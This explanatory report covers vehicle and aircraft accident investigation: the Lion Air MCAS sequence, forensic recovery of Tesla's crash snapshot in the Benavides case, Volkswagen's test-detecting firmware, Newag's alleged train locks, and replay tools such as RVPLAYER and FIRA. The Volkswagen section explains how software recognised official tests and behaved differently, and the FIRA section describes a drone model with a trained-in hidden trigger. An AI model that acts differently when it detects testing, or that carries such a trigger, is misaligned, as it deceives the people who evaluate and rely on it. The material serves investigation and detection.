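The pilots' electric switches, an automatic command, or the hand-turned trim wheels could move the stabiliser. The recorder stored the pilots' electric commands separately from the automatic ones, and during the struggle the pilots were trimming the other way. The autopilot can also trim automatically, but the recorder showed no sign that it was ever engaged on this flight. That left the speed trim system, which contains both MCAS and an older function that helps hold the aircraft's speed.

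Flap position helps to separate those two functions, because MCAS works only with the flaps retracted. The ten-second command began at 23:22:33 UTC, when the flaps reached that position. Some automatic trimming occurred over the next minute and a quarter, after the crew had begun to extend the flaps again. KNKT does not attribute it to MCAS, and it probably came from the older function. From 23:25:27, with the flaps fully retracted again, there were repeated nose-down commands, nearly all of which KNKT labels as MCAS.

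The direction of the commands also fits. The older function trims the nose up as the aircraft speeds up, but in the final dive the automatic commands were still pushing the nose down as the speed increased.

The size and speed of the movement are another check on which mode was active. MCAS moves the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees at low speed, so a full command takes a little over nine seconds. The recorded command lasted about ten seconds and moved the trim from 6.1 to 3.8 units, or 2.3 degrees. The aircraft's ordinary electric trim runs more slowly with the flaps retracted.

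The timing of the commands is harder to explain any other way. When a pilot used the electric trim switches, MCAS stopped, and if the angle of attack still appeared too high, it started again five seconds after the pilot let go. In KNKT's timeline, the captain's nose-up inputs ended at about 23:25:35, 23:25:55, 23:26:12 and 23:26:24, and MCAS resumed about five seconds after each, at 23:25:40, 23:26:00, 23:26:17 and 23:26:29. The next gap was about ten seconds, but five-second gaps followed after that. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots after the final flap retraction.

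The angle-of-attack data show why MCAS activated. The left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right from the take-off run until the recording ended. MCAS used only the sensor on the same side as the active flight-control computer. The left computer becomes active when the aircraft powers up, and this was the first flight of the day, so KNKT concluded that MCAS was using the faulty left sensor.

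A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, but the recorder still held data from earlier flights. The 21-degree difference first appeared on the previous day's flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, immediately after engineers had replaced the left sensor. That sensor contains two separate measuring devices, called resolvers, one of which feeds the stall warning that shakes the control column. Comparing the two resolvers would not have revealed the fault. American investigators, working with Boeing and the sensor's manufacturer, showed that a switch left in the wrong position on a repair shop's test equipment could introduce the same error into both. KNKT treats this as a possible cause. An extra signal helps identify a hidden fault only if the fault does not affect it in the same way.

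Comparing the left sensor with the right would have worked, and the aircraft was supposed to have an alert that did this. Because of an error in Boeing's display software, the alert appeared only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had done and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 but regarded the alert as supplementary and planned to fix the software in a 2020 update. After the crash, it maintained that the missing alert was not a safety issue but brought the fix forward.

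KNKT also inferred pilots' actions from indirect evidence. On the flight from Denpasar, the captain used two cutout switches that disconnect the electric trim motor, and investigators could see the effect in the trim data. At one point the computer commanded the nose down but the trim position did not change, which indicated that the motor was disconnected. Later the commands moved the stabiliser again, so the motor was back on, and then they stopped having any effect. From about 14:34 UTC the trim position changed without any electric command, which indicated that the crew was turning the trim wheel by hand. The captain's account matches this sequence.

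The crew could not see which function was trimming the nose down, but disconnecting the motor stopped it, reconnecting the motor brought it back almost immediately, and disconnecting it again let them fly on to Jakarta. The captain had in effect run an experiment, which showed that the cause was in the electric trim. He could not identify MCAS because he did not know it existed. In the airline's reporting system he wrote that the speed trim system was "running to the wrong direction", and suspected the difference between the airspeed readings. His diagnosis, like the filter's output for the burst tyre, was the closest match among the known explanations.

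That crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. Boeing's safety assessment had assumed that pilots would notice an unexpected stabiliser movement from the spinning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the force on the column, and would respond within three seconds. Pilots on both flights did pull back on the column about that quickly, but KNKT distinguishes reacting to the force from understanding its cause. The pilots had several alerts to deal with at once, and the noise of the column shaker may have masked the sound of the trim wheel. MCAS also moved the stabiliser intermittently, whereas the pilots had trained for a runaway stabiliser that keeps moving. The crew of flight 610 never identified the fault as a runaway and did not use the cutout switches.

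The Denpasar captain did not mention the cutout switches or the column shaker in the aircraft's maintenance log, and someone moved the switches back to normal after landing. The engineer in Jakarta therefore worked on the airspeed and altitude faults that the captain had entered. KNKT noted that finding the switches at cutout would have given the engineer another clue.

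## Recovering evidence from the device and its code

The engineer in Jakarta lost a clue because someone had moved two switches. Evidence inside a computer is even easier to disturb, because a computer writes to its own storage whenever it is on. Many vehicles hold far more data than the rules require, but investigators have to extract it without changing it and convince others that they didn't.

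### From a wrecked car to a readable record

An investigator starts by securing the hardware, because insurers often write off a crashed car and sell it for parts. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), the lawyer Mike Nelson advises owners to have the insurer put the car on hold, and Philip Koopman advises them to make sure that nobody touches the computer. Switching the computer on can damage the evidence, since the software starts writing new log entries and may download an update. Leaving it off loses any data held only in working memory, but a badly crashed car has often lost power already.

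Technicians next copy the storage bit by bit. Unlike an ordinary copy, which contains only the files that the operating system lists, this copy, or image, also includes space marked as empty, where deleted files may survive. Technicians can read the memory chip through contacts on the circuit board, or remove it and put it in a reader, so the car's own software never runs. They then compute a hash of the image, a value that changes if even one bit of the image does. Anyone can check that another copy is exact by comparing its hash with the original. The hash can't show what happened to the chip before copying, and an image of encrypted storage is useless without the key.

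Deleted files are often recoverable because deletion usually removes only the file's name and marks its space as free. The contents remain until new data overwrites them. A program can search the free space for patterns that mark the start of known file types. In a TAR archive, a common format for bundling files, a 512-byte block before each file holds the file's name, its size and a checksum, so the program can find that block and work out how much data should follow.

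Deleted files can often be recovered only in part. Suppose a deleted file takes up 100 megabytes out of 10 gigabytes of free space, and the computer then writes another gigabyte at random positions in that space. About a tenth of the file is lost, and the chance that all of its roughly 25,000 storage blocks survive is practically zero. Real systems tend to write in long runs, so a file may survive intact or lose one large piece. Some devices also erase freed space in the background, leaving nothing to recover. An investigator therefore needs a way to tell whether a recovered file is complete, such as a checksum stored elsewhere.

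A complete file may still be unreadable if only the maker knows the format. Suppose a log field contains the number 3, and the investigator suspects the field gives the state of lane centring. The investigator can test this by putting lane centring into each of its states on an identical car with the same software version and watching which number appears. This works for states the investigator can produce on demand, but the number for a rare fault may stay unexplained, and an update can change what the numbers mean.

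The investigator also has to align the clocks, because each computer in a car may keep its own time. Two events that both devices recorded, such as a hard brake and an airbag firing, are enough to align a pair of clocks. If the camera's clock was 2.0 seconds ahead of the other at the first event and 2.6 seconds ahead at the second, ten minutes later, it was probably about 2.3 seconds ahead midway between them. A single shared event gives the offset but not the drift, and an error of half a second can reverse the apparent order of a warning and the driver's response.

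The investigator keeps a custody record throughout, showing who held the device and each copy, when, and what they did with it. Without this record, the other side can argue that someone else caused what the investigator found.

### The Benavides crash

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

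The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what a Tesla normally does after a crash. The car's computer packs its crash data into a TAR file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sends it to the company. Tesla's servers unpack the file and index it by the IDs of the Autopilot computer and the trip. Tesla can then produce an "augmented" video of what the car detected and commanded. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that McGee's car uploaded its snapshot within about three minutes, received an acknowledgement and unlinked its own copy, leaving Tesla with the only copy that anyone could easily open.

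David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, asked Tesla for the data in May 2019. He testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what to put in his letter. Tesla sent data from the car's entertainment system and a video from the front camera, but no snapshot.

In June, Riso took the Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that a technician arranged to connect it to a similar car, attempted a download and told Riso that the file was corrupted. The technician, who usually dealt with damaged batteries, had no forensic training and took no steps to protect the data before powering up the computer. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' accident reconstruction expert, said that powering it up began to overwrite the stored data. Nobody had made an image first, so any data it overwrote could not be recovered.

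The computer then stayed in police storage for five years. The plaintiffs, Benavides's family and Angulo, obtained it in August 2024, and both sides inspected it that October. A hacker known as greentheonly read the data at chip level, bypassing Tesla's software, while a former Secret Service specialist certified the process and made four forensic copies. According to the Washington Post, as quoted by FlowingData, the hacker soon found data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Electrek reports that the experts also recovered the snapshot's name, its checksum and its path on Tesla's server. These details let the plaintiffs demand that specific file instead of asking Tesla to search again. Tesla produced it, with logs showing that the server had held it since 18:16 Pacific time on the day of the crash. That was 21:16 in Florida, which is consistent with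 when the crash happened.

Tesla had said for years that the car never sent the snapshot. It told the court that it had searched under both identifiers and found nothing, and that its mistake was therefore reasonable or at worst negligent. One of its Autopilot managers testified that somebody at Tesla had most plausibly deleted the data, probably along with a large batch of other files. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of deliberately hiding and trying to destroy evidence, and asked the court to decide the case in their favour for that reason. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom refused. She found that Tesla had been negligent, was not persuaded that it had acted wilfully, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs.

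Electrek calls the episode a cover-up, which goes further than the court did. But the judge ruled before the trial. At the trial, the technician changed his account of who had asked him for a sworn declaration that he had never powered up the computer.

### What the snapshot showed

The same court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts that the two sides agreed on. Most of the times below come from the car's log, so the intervals between those times are reliable even if the car's clock was wrong. The radar time assumes a constant speed of 62 mph.

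| Time before impact | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 66.1 s | Visual alert that cruise control will not brake | Agreed |
| At least 3.8 s | Radar detects the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away | Plaintiffs' claim |
| 1.65 s | Autopilot aborts with a visual alert and gives no cause | Agreed |
| 0 s | Impact, with no collision warning or emergency braking beforehand | Agreed |

At 62 mph the car covered about 46 metres in the last 1.65 seconds, so the final alert came too late to help a driver who was looking at the floor. The abort resembles those in NHTSA's first-responder crashes, and the record again does not include the reason for it.

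Accounts of the warnings conflict. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* states that Autopilot never alerted the driver, which contradicts the agreed facts. Electrek reports no record of a "Take Over Immediately" alert, while Kushner describes one in the rebuilt video. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) counts one audible and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds. The order includes a statement that McGee received no further alerts after the one about braking. That statement is wrong about the abort, but it would fit Tesla's count of one audible alert if that alert came between 75 and 66 seconds before impact. None of these accounts includes a warning about the Tahoe itself.

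The snapshot did not fully establish which mode the car was in. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was still engaged to some degree, that the car was still steering, and that McGee had overridden the 45 mph limit with the accelerator. They disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had also suspended Autopilot's control of speed and its emergency braking. Even a perfect record of pedal, speed and steering can't resolve this, because it depends on how the software was written to respond to the pedal.

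The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. The plaintiffs argued that the system had therefore detected the danger and failed to act. Tesla replied that emergency braking in 2019 covered only obstacles in the car's own lane, and that no car then on sale could have prevented the crash. According to Electrek, the recovered data also contained a map flag marking the area as restricted for Autosteer, which stayed on anyway. This supported the plaintiffs' argument that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on such roads.

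In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and the award against Tesla was about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla blames McGee alone, noting that he was speeding in the dark with his foot on the accelerator. It also argues that the evidence about its handling of the data unfairly inflamed the jury. It writes that the plaintiffs' own experts confirmed that the relevant data had not been deleted or corrupted. That helps Tesla against the charge of destroying evidence, but it also means the police got a wrong answer at the service centre in 2019.

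The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom let the verdict stand in February 2026. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The plaintiffs argue that the jury heard enough to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash, according to Curley's *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (2026). Curley's *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (2026) reports that in November Tesla again urged the court to throw out the verdict. No decision had been reported as of early December.

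### Volkswagen's test mode

The investigators in the Benavides case knew which event they wanted to explain. Volkswagen's diesel cars, by contrast, changed mode unannounced on almost every drive, and for years no outsider knew about the second mode. The cars' emissions certificates described only the mode used in the laboratory.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the first public evidence in a 2014 study for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation. They fitted portable exhaust analysers to three diesel cars and drove them in ordinary traffic. Two Volkswagens emitted roughly 15 to 35 times and 5 to 20 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, respectively. Both met the limit on laboratory rollers, where the car follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road.

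This proved that the Volkswagens behaved differently but did not explain why. Hills, cold air and hard acceleration also raise emissions, and Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and unexpected driving conditions. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but Californian regulators tested them again and still found excess emissions. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to the regulators that the cars contained a defeat device, the legal term for a design that weakens emission controls in normal use. About 11 million cars worldwide had the defeat device software.

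In *How They Did It* (2017), Moritz Contag and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the firmware, the software stored in the engine's control computer. The official test schedules are public, so anyone can calculate how far a car will have travelled at each second of a test. Volkswagen's software stored pairs of curves giving the minimum and maximum distance for particular tests. While the car's distance stayed between the two curves of any pair, the software could treat the drive as a test.

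The old European test shows why this works so well. A car covers about 4 kilometres in the urban part of the test, which lasts 780 seconds. A commuter driving steadily at 50 km/h would cover nearly 11 kilometres in that time and would leave the band long before the end. The result of the check influenced emission controls such as exhaust recirculation, which lowers nitrogen oxides by feeding some exhaust back into the engine. The function's name referred to engine acoustics, so someone reading a list of functions would have had little reason to suspect it.

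Reading machine code by hand is slow, so the researchers wrote a program to search other firmware for the same structure. Without running the code, the program traces how values move through the calculations and looks for places where the software uses the elapsed time to look up two curves and compares both results with the distance travelled. The researchers tested about 900 firmware images and found a potential defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years. The images were not a random sample of cars, so these figures do not give the share of vehicles affected. The settings stored with a flagged routine may also switch it off.

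The search also finds only the kind of condition it is designed to find. In a Fiat 500X, the researchers discovered a simpler condition that used only the time since the engine started. It cut back an emission control after 26 minutes and 40 seconds, while the old European test lasts just under 20 minutes. A program looking for pairs of distance curves would miss that code, so a clean result does not show that a car has no hidden mode.

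### The Newag trains

In Poland, the suspected mode change left Impuls regional trains, made by the Polish company Newag, unable to start after work at independent workshops. Some trains displayed messages about faults that mechanics could not find. SPS, an independent repair firm, turned to Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, who extracted the software from the trains' computers and analysed it.

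Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) ("Polish train maker sues hackers. The company has a nerve after what it did") summarises two of the conditions that the researchers reported would lock a train. One was a counter that locked the train if it stood out of service for too many days, as a train does during a major overhaul. The other used GPS to lock the train at independent workshops. At a hackers' conference in December 2023, the researchers, who got the trains running again, also described an undocumented sequence of cab controls that released a lock.

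If the researchers are right, the change was misleading as well as unannounced, because the message on the screen pointed mechanics to a fault that did not exist. A workshop could have replaced one working component after another without finding the cause.

Newag denies all of this. According to wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki* ("Newag v. Matysiak. Giant comments on MP's immunity"), it maintains that the alleged actions never took place, and that before the researchers went public it had told the authorities it suspected unauthorised changes to the trains' software. It also commissioned an audit from an expert at a scientific institution, who, it says, did not confirm the mechanisms. The audit is weaker evidence than the hard proof described in Super Biznes' *Newag chce uchylenia immunitetu posłanki Matysiak! W tle afera z pociągami Impuls* ("Newag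 wants MP Matysiak's immunity lifted! Impuls trains affair in the background"), because Newag paid for it and did not specify, in its reported statement, which software the expert examined. If the expert examined clean code from the company's archive, the result would not contradict locks found in code from a train.

Custody matters here as much as it did in Florida. If the locking code was in the trains, the question is who put it there. An image from a train that only Newag had serviced would be strong evidence of who did, as would a comparison between the files Newag originally installed and those the researchers read out. The researchers could also strengthen their case with hashes taken when they first copied each computer.

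Newag is suing SPS and members of Dragon Sector for more than 6.4 million złoty in Warsaw, for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition, and for more than 5.1 million in Gdańsk, for alleged damage to its reputation and other claims. Both cases were pending in March 2026. Newag also argues that outsiders who tamper with the code could endanger passengers. This is a fair concern about modified software, but reading a copy of the code does not alter the train. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's market practices. Newag has also asked parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, an MP who raised questions about the trains, so that it can take her to court. The responsible committee cancelled its session on the request but may return to it.

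### What data and code can prove

Data from a device show what it recorded in one event. The snapshot from McGee's car shows that Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact, but it can't show how often Autopilot aborts like that or what it would have done if McGee had lifted his foot. Code shows what a system could do. Volkswagen's curves show the conditions for the second mode in every car with that firmware and those settings, including cars no one has tested, but not which mode a particular car was in on a particular day.

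Evidence from the device and evidence from its code can fill gaps in each other. McGee's log did not give the reason for the abort, but the code that handles aborts might have narrowed it down. Similarly, the code that reads the accelerator could have shown whether the pedal suspended emergency braking. For the trains, a log showing a GPS position inside a rival's workshop and a lock flag set at that moment would connect the reported code to an actual breakdown. Investigators can also run the code on recorded inputs, although this has its own difficulties.

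Neither kind of evidence establishes intent. Unlinking the snapshot after the upload is an ordinary way to free storage, though it looks suspicious in a lawsuit. Code can make an innocent explanation less likely if its conditions are narrow enough. A timer that changes the engine's behaviour after 26 minutes might have a technical purpose, but curves that trace the official test schedules are hard to explain as anything but test detection. The code still does not show who ordered the test detection or who knew about it.

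In Volkswagen's case, that information came from people and documents. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and accepted a detailed statement of facts. According to the statement, engineers suspected around 2012 that some cars were staying in test mode on the road and that this was damaging their exhaust systems. To recognise tests more reliably, they had the software also check the steering wheel angle, since nobody steers on laboratory rollers.

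## Replaying an incident to find the change that caused it

Volkswagen signed a detailed account of what its software did, but few companies do. Without such an account, investigators can test an explanation by rerunning the incident in a simulator with one thing changed and checking whether the accident still happens.

A replay starts from the vehicle's state at some moment before the accident. The simulator runs the recorded commands through a copy of the control software in their original order, adds an estimate of anything the log left out, such as wind, and calculates where the vehicle goes. If the simulated path matches the real one, the investigator can use the replay for experiments.

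### Looking for an unlogged dropout

A bend pushes the simplified car from earlier outwards by 10 centimetres a second, and lane centring, when active, halves the car's distance from the middle of the lane every second. The log has no field for lane centring, but dashcam footage shows the car 11, 16, 24 and 36 centimetres off centre after each of the first four seconds. The investigator can replay the bend with lane centring dropping out at a different moment each time.

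| Simulated dropout | Distance off centre after 1, 2, 3 and 4 s (cm) | Average gap from the footage (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | 6.4 |
| After 3 s | 10, 15, 17.5, 27.5 | 4.3 |
| After 2 s | 10, 15, 25, 35 | 1.0 |
| After 1 s | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 3.8 |
| At the start | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 3.8 |

If the footage is accurate to a centimetre or so, only a dropout after two seconds fits. If its typical error is 10 centimetres, it can't distinguish between the dropouts. Even perfect footage couldn't distinguish between the last two rows, because the car starts in the middle of the lane, where lane centring has nothing to correct.

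If the bend continues and lane centring drops out after two seconds, the car's tyre reaches the line, 90 centimetres away, after nine and a half seconds. If the investigator leaves lane centring on, the car settles about 20 centimetres off centre and doesn't reach the line, so the dropout was a cause of the crossing. But the car would also have stayed in its lane on a straight road. A replay shows which conditions were necessary for the accident, and the investigator still has to decide which of them to blame.

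### Separating the wind from the drone

Replaying a real incident is harder because the outside forces are unknown, and the recorded sensor readings can't stand in for them. Suppose a drone crashed in a gust and the investigator wants to know whether a gentler control setting would have prevented the crash. The recorded positions already include the effects of the old setting, so if the simulator feeds them to the control software, the software receives the readings of a crashing drone whatever commands it sends.

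*RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022) estimates the outside forces separately. It uses standard equations of motion, with coefficients fitted to the vehicle's normal flights, to predict how the drone should accelerate in still air for a given motor command. It then subtracts this prediction from the measured acceleration to estimate the push from outside. If the motors should accelerate the drone eastwards at 2 metres per second squared and the measured acceleration is only 1.5, the push is −0.5. In a replay with a gentler setting, the motors might produce only 1.2, and the simulator adds the same −0.5 to get 0.7.

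Recording the push 400 times a second would fill the drone's memory card, so RVPLAYER records it often only when the prediction is poor. It compares the current prediction error with the largest error seen in normal flights. When the error is a tenth of that maximum, RVPLAYER records at a tenth of the full rate, and when the error is above the maximum, it records on every cycle. It also saves every command and change of setting, and saves positions and sensor readings twice a second.

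In the researchers' tests, the average replay stayed within 0.73 metres of the real position and 6.4 degrees of the real tilt. Without the estimated push, the position errors were more than four times as large.

### A crash from log to cause

In the accident the paper describes in most detail, a delivery drone running ArduPilot crashes during a sharp turn in a strong gust. Days earlier, an attacker had raised a setting called VEL_XY_P from 0.6 to 5.7, which left the same record as an operator's typing mistake would have.

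The setting is a gain, a number that determines how hard the software corrects errors in horizontal speed. If the drone is 1 metre per second too slow, the software commands an extra 0.6 metres per second squared of acceleration with the old gain and 5.7 with the new one. In steady, straight flight there is almost no error to correct, so the drone completed several deliveries normally. The turn in the gust produced a large error, and the software overcorrected until it lost control of the drone. Changing a gain changes how the drone responds to its inputs, so it is a change of mode, even though the logged flight mode stays the same.

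The log contained the change that caused the incident, but also many legitimate changes, including five to the same controller. Replaying the incident under different conditions distinguishes the cause from the others.

| Change to VEL_XY_P | Estimated wind | Other setting changes | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Left out | Kept | No crash |
| Kept | Included | Kept | Crash |
| Removed | Included | Kept | Drone recovers |
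| Kept | Included | One removed | Crash |

Both the high gain and the gust were necessary for the crash. Choi and colleagues call the gain the root cause and the gust the trigger, which is reasonable because a delivery drone has to cope with gusts.

When there are more possible causes, trying combinations by hand becomes impractical. In another test, the researchers made eight changes to a real quadcopter's settings, which gives 256 possible combinations, and then crashed it with a wind machine. RVPLAYER searched these with a genetic algorithm, which tries a batch of combinations, keeps the best and recombines them. The best combinations prevent the crash while undoing the fewest changes. The drone must also still fly its mission; otherwise, a change that kept it on the ground would count as a solution. After four rounds of 20 combinations, RVPLAYER correctly identified the responsible setting.

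It found the right setting or settings in all 12 of the paper's tampering cases, two of which involved a pair of settings. Each search took 112 to 178 replays and 33 to 141 minutes.

### When the replay does not crash

If the full replay doesn't reproduce the crash, RVPLAYER treats this as a sign that a sensor gave false readings. It first compares the last GPS position with the wreck's location. If they agree, it uses the GPS to check the next sensor, and so on until one fails the check. It identified the false sensor in all 23 attacks of this kind, and usually found when the false readings began to within about a second.

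An investigator can date the change by hand. Suppose someone feeds a drone false GPS positions that drift from its true position by half a metre a second, starting at second 3. The investigator compares the GPS positions with those calculated from the motion sensors, which have a slight error. From second 0 to second 6 the gap is 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.66, 1.25 and 1.86 metres. It grows by 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.57, 0.59 and 0.61 metres, and these increases change by 0.02, 0.02, 0.52, 0.02 and 0.02. The jump of 0.52 occurs at second 3, when the false positions began to drift.

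An unlogged change of mode would also make the replay inaccurate, because the simulator would be running the wrong mode. RVPLAYER would then probably find no faulty sensor and could not identify the cause. Since RVPLAYER can add changes to a replay as well as remove them, the investigator could still insert a suspected change at different moments and look for the best match, as with the lane-centring dropout.

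### From the change to the code

Replay can show that a gain of 5.7 caused a crash but not why the software accepted it. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes MAYDAY, a tool that traces an accident back to the code without repeating the flight. Before the flight, MAYDAY adds logging to the program's basic blocks (stretches of code without branches) that calculate how the drone should move, about 40% of the total.

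A drone's controllers form a chain. The position controller sets a target speed, the speed controller sets a target acceleration, and so on down to the motors. After a crash, MAYDAY searches backwards for the first controller to go wrong, then follows the recorded program path back from there to the input that caused the failure.

One of the paper's cases resembles the delivery crash. An operator raised the same kind of gain after the drone picked up a package, and the drone crashed after its next turn. MAYDAY traced the failure back more than 9,000 control cycles to the operator's command and narrowed the search to 89 lines of code. There the researchers found that ArduPilot accepted any value for the gain during flight. The developers had added a check, but it ran only before take-off. According to Kim and colleagues, the developers replied that checking every setting might make the program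 too large for the smallest flight computers it supports.

In another case, an operator slowed a drone from 2 metres a second to 15 centimetres a second to film a site, and the drone then did not respond to any command to speed up. Its actual speed matched its target speed, so MAYDAY traced the fault to the step before, where the operator's command should have changed the target. The code there should have rejected any new speed below 20 centimetres a second, but a programmer had used the wrong variable, so it checked the current speed instead. The drone therefore accepted the slow speed while it was flying at 2 metres a second, then rejected every new speed once it had slowed below the limit.

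The paper covers ten simulated accidents caused by real ArduPilot bugs. MAYDAY led to the bug in every case, leaving between 22 and 137 lines to read. The same kind of analysis left more than 4,000 basic blocks without the added logging and at most 50 with it. But the researchers chose bugs of the kind MAYDAY was meant to find. When Choi and colleagues ran it on their 12 tampering cases, it pointed to the right region of code in six. In the delivery crash, the gust made every controller look abnormal within a tenth of a second, and MAYDAY wrongly identified the position controller as the source instead of the speed controller.

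### Replaying a driving accident

An automated car reacts to what its cameras detect as well as to physical forces, so a replay has to rebuild the scene. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) records the positions of the car and the road users around it and recreates them in a driving simulator. It then runs two separate searches for the smallest change that prevents the accident. The first changes only the surroundings, for example by moving or removing a vehicle or switching a traffic light. The second restores the surroundings and changes the settings of the car's software.

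In the paper's main example, an open-source driving system called LAV stopped unnecessarily in a simulated roundabout, where a car behind could have hit it. Removing a red truck ahead prevented the stop. The truck looked enough like a red light that LAV's braking model gave a probability of about 0.2 that LAV should brake, and LAV braked at anything above 0.1. Raising this threshold also prevented the stop, but raising the speed limit did not.

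Baidu's Apollo, a much larger driving system, has 1,114 settings. To shorten the search, ROCAS compares the messages that the software's modules exchange in the accident with those in the accident-free run from its first stage, and looks for the module whose messages diverged first. It then searches only that module's settings. This removes about 86% of the candidates on average, and a whole investigation takes a little over two hours, whereas a search through all the modules found nothing in twelve hours.

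Feng and colleagues collected 144 simulated accidents from earlier research and sorted them into 12 types. ROCAS found a responsible setting for each of ten types. In the other two, no setting could have helped because the software lacked a feature, such as a way to avoid being hit from the side by another vehicle. The number of types is more informative than the number of accidents, because three types account for 116 of the 144. In one of these three, Apollo treated a slow car as parked because it was moving at 0.98 metres a second, just below the 0.99 threshold for a moving object. The accident did not happen when the car moved at 1.2 metres a second or when the threshold was lowered to 0.5.

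A setting that prevents one accident may cause others. When LAV stopped for the wrong traffic light, ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, which might also make the car drive through real red lights. The researchers tested the new settings on 200 slight variations of the original runs and found that the cars completed more of their trips, but this is weak evidence that they still stop at red lights. According to the paper, ROCAS can help tune settings but not fix them. A setting that prevents the accident when adjusted may also never have changed. LAV's threshold may have been 0.1 from the start, and only an older copy of the settings would show whether it was different before.

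### When the software itself is lost

All of these methods need the software as it was at the time of the accident. Some drones carry an image-recognition model that keeps learning during flight, so its weights come to differ from those of the copy on the ground. If the drone is lost, only the outdated copy remains, and it may pass every test.

*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik et al., 2026) illustrates the danger with a drone that follows tanks. The enemy puts a mark on its tanks, and the drone's model gradually learns to look for the mark. When a tank appears without it, the drone loses its target and hovers, which makes it easy to shoot down or capture. No component has failed and no mode has changed, so the drone's telemetry shows no fault.

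FIRA, the researchers' tool, has the drone send back a small part of what its model has learned. Before the flight, FIRA analyses the firmware to find which modules pass data to which, and identifies the groups of weights that most affect each of the model's answers. During the flight, the drone radios the latest values for the most important groups, about 70 out of 960 on the slowest link, along with a selection of messages between modules. After a loss, FIRA starts from the first abnormal motor output and follows the messages back to see whether the model's decisions led to it. It then puts the received weights into the ground copy of the model and scans it for signs that someone has trained in a hidden trigger.

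FIRA correctly identified the model as the cause in 46 of 48 simulated crashes. However, these covered only 16 different situations (four missions on four versions of flight software), each tested at three radio speeds. The model had learned a harmful trigger in all of them, so a program that always blamed the model would have scored 48 out of 48. The result therefore doesn't show how often FIRA would blame a healthy model. One of the two misses came at the middle radio speed, although FIRA had succeeded at the slowest. The extra weights sent at the middle speed were mostly harmless, and they hid the signs of tampering.

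The patched copy is also too incomplete for a replay. On the landing mission, the trigger fooled the fully updated model 82% of the time, but it fooled a copy patched over the slowest link only 14% of the time. An investigator who showed that copy the fatal image would usually fail to reproduce the error. The drone also doesn't send its camera images, so the investigator wouldn't have the fatal image.

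The table compares the four systems. The recording rates are averages, converted to the same unit.

| System | Evidence it needs | What it produces | Data recorded or sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAYDAY | Source code and a log of the program's path | A short list of code to read | About 740 kB a second |
| RVPLAYER | Commands, estimated outside forces and a model of the vehicle | The smallest set of changes that prevents the crash, or a false sensor | About 2 kB a second in the delivery example |
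| ROCAS | Positions of road users and messages between modules | An object in the scene and a setting | About 1,000 kB a second |
| FIRA | Some of the model's new weights and messages between modules | A chain of events and a verdict on the model | About 12 to 125 kB a second by radio, for the weights |

At MAYDAY's logging rate, a half-hour flight produces 1.3 gigabytes, which fits easily on a memory card. But the delivery drone's gain changed days before the crash, and a log that fills quickly may have lost the record of that change by then. RVPLAYER's low logging rate matters most in such cases.

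### How far to trust a replay

Most of the accidents in these tests took place in simulators. ROCAS replayed its accidents in the same kind of artificial world that produced them, so its tests give little evidence of how well a simulator reproduces a real road. Three of the four papers share an author, Xiangyu Zhang of Purdue University, and RVPLAYER's own developers ran the comparison that favours it over MAYDAY.

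Choi and colleagues compared simulated what-if runs with real flights. They flew a drone round a square while changing three settings, then repeated the flight five times for each of several combinations of changes left out. Simulated replays of the first flight, with the same changes left out, came close to the real results. This supports the method only for ordinary flight, because the breeze was light and the drone never crashed. A model fitted to normal flights is likely to be less accurate at steep angles in a strong wind, when an investigator most needs it.

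Small errors in a replay also build up. RVPLAYER corrects them by regularly moving the simulated drone to its recorded position, which makes sense while the replay should follow the real flight. Once the investigator removes the cause of the crash, the drone should leave the recorded path, so the log can no longer correct it. An error of 0.7 metres hardly matters when checking whether the drone falls out of the sky, but it is too large to show whether the drone would have missed a branch that the real one clipped by 30 centimetres.

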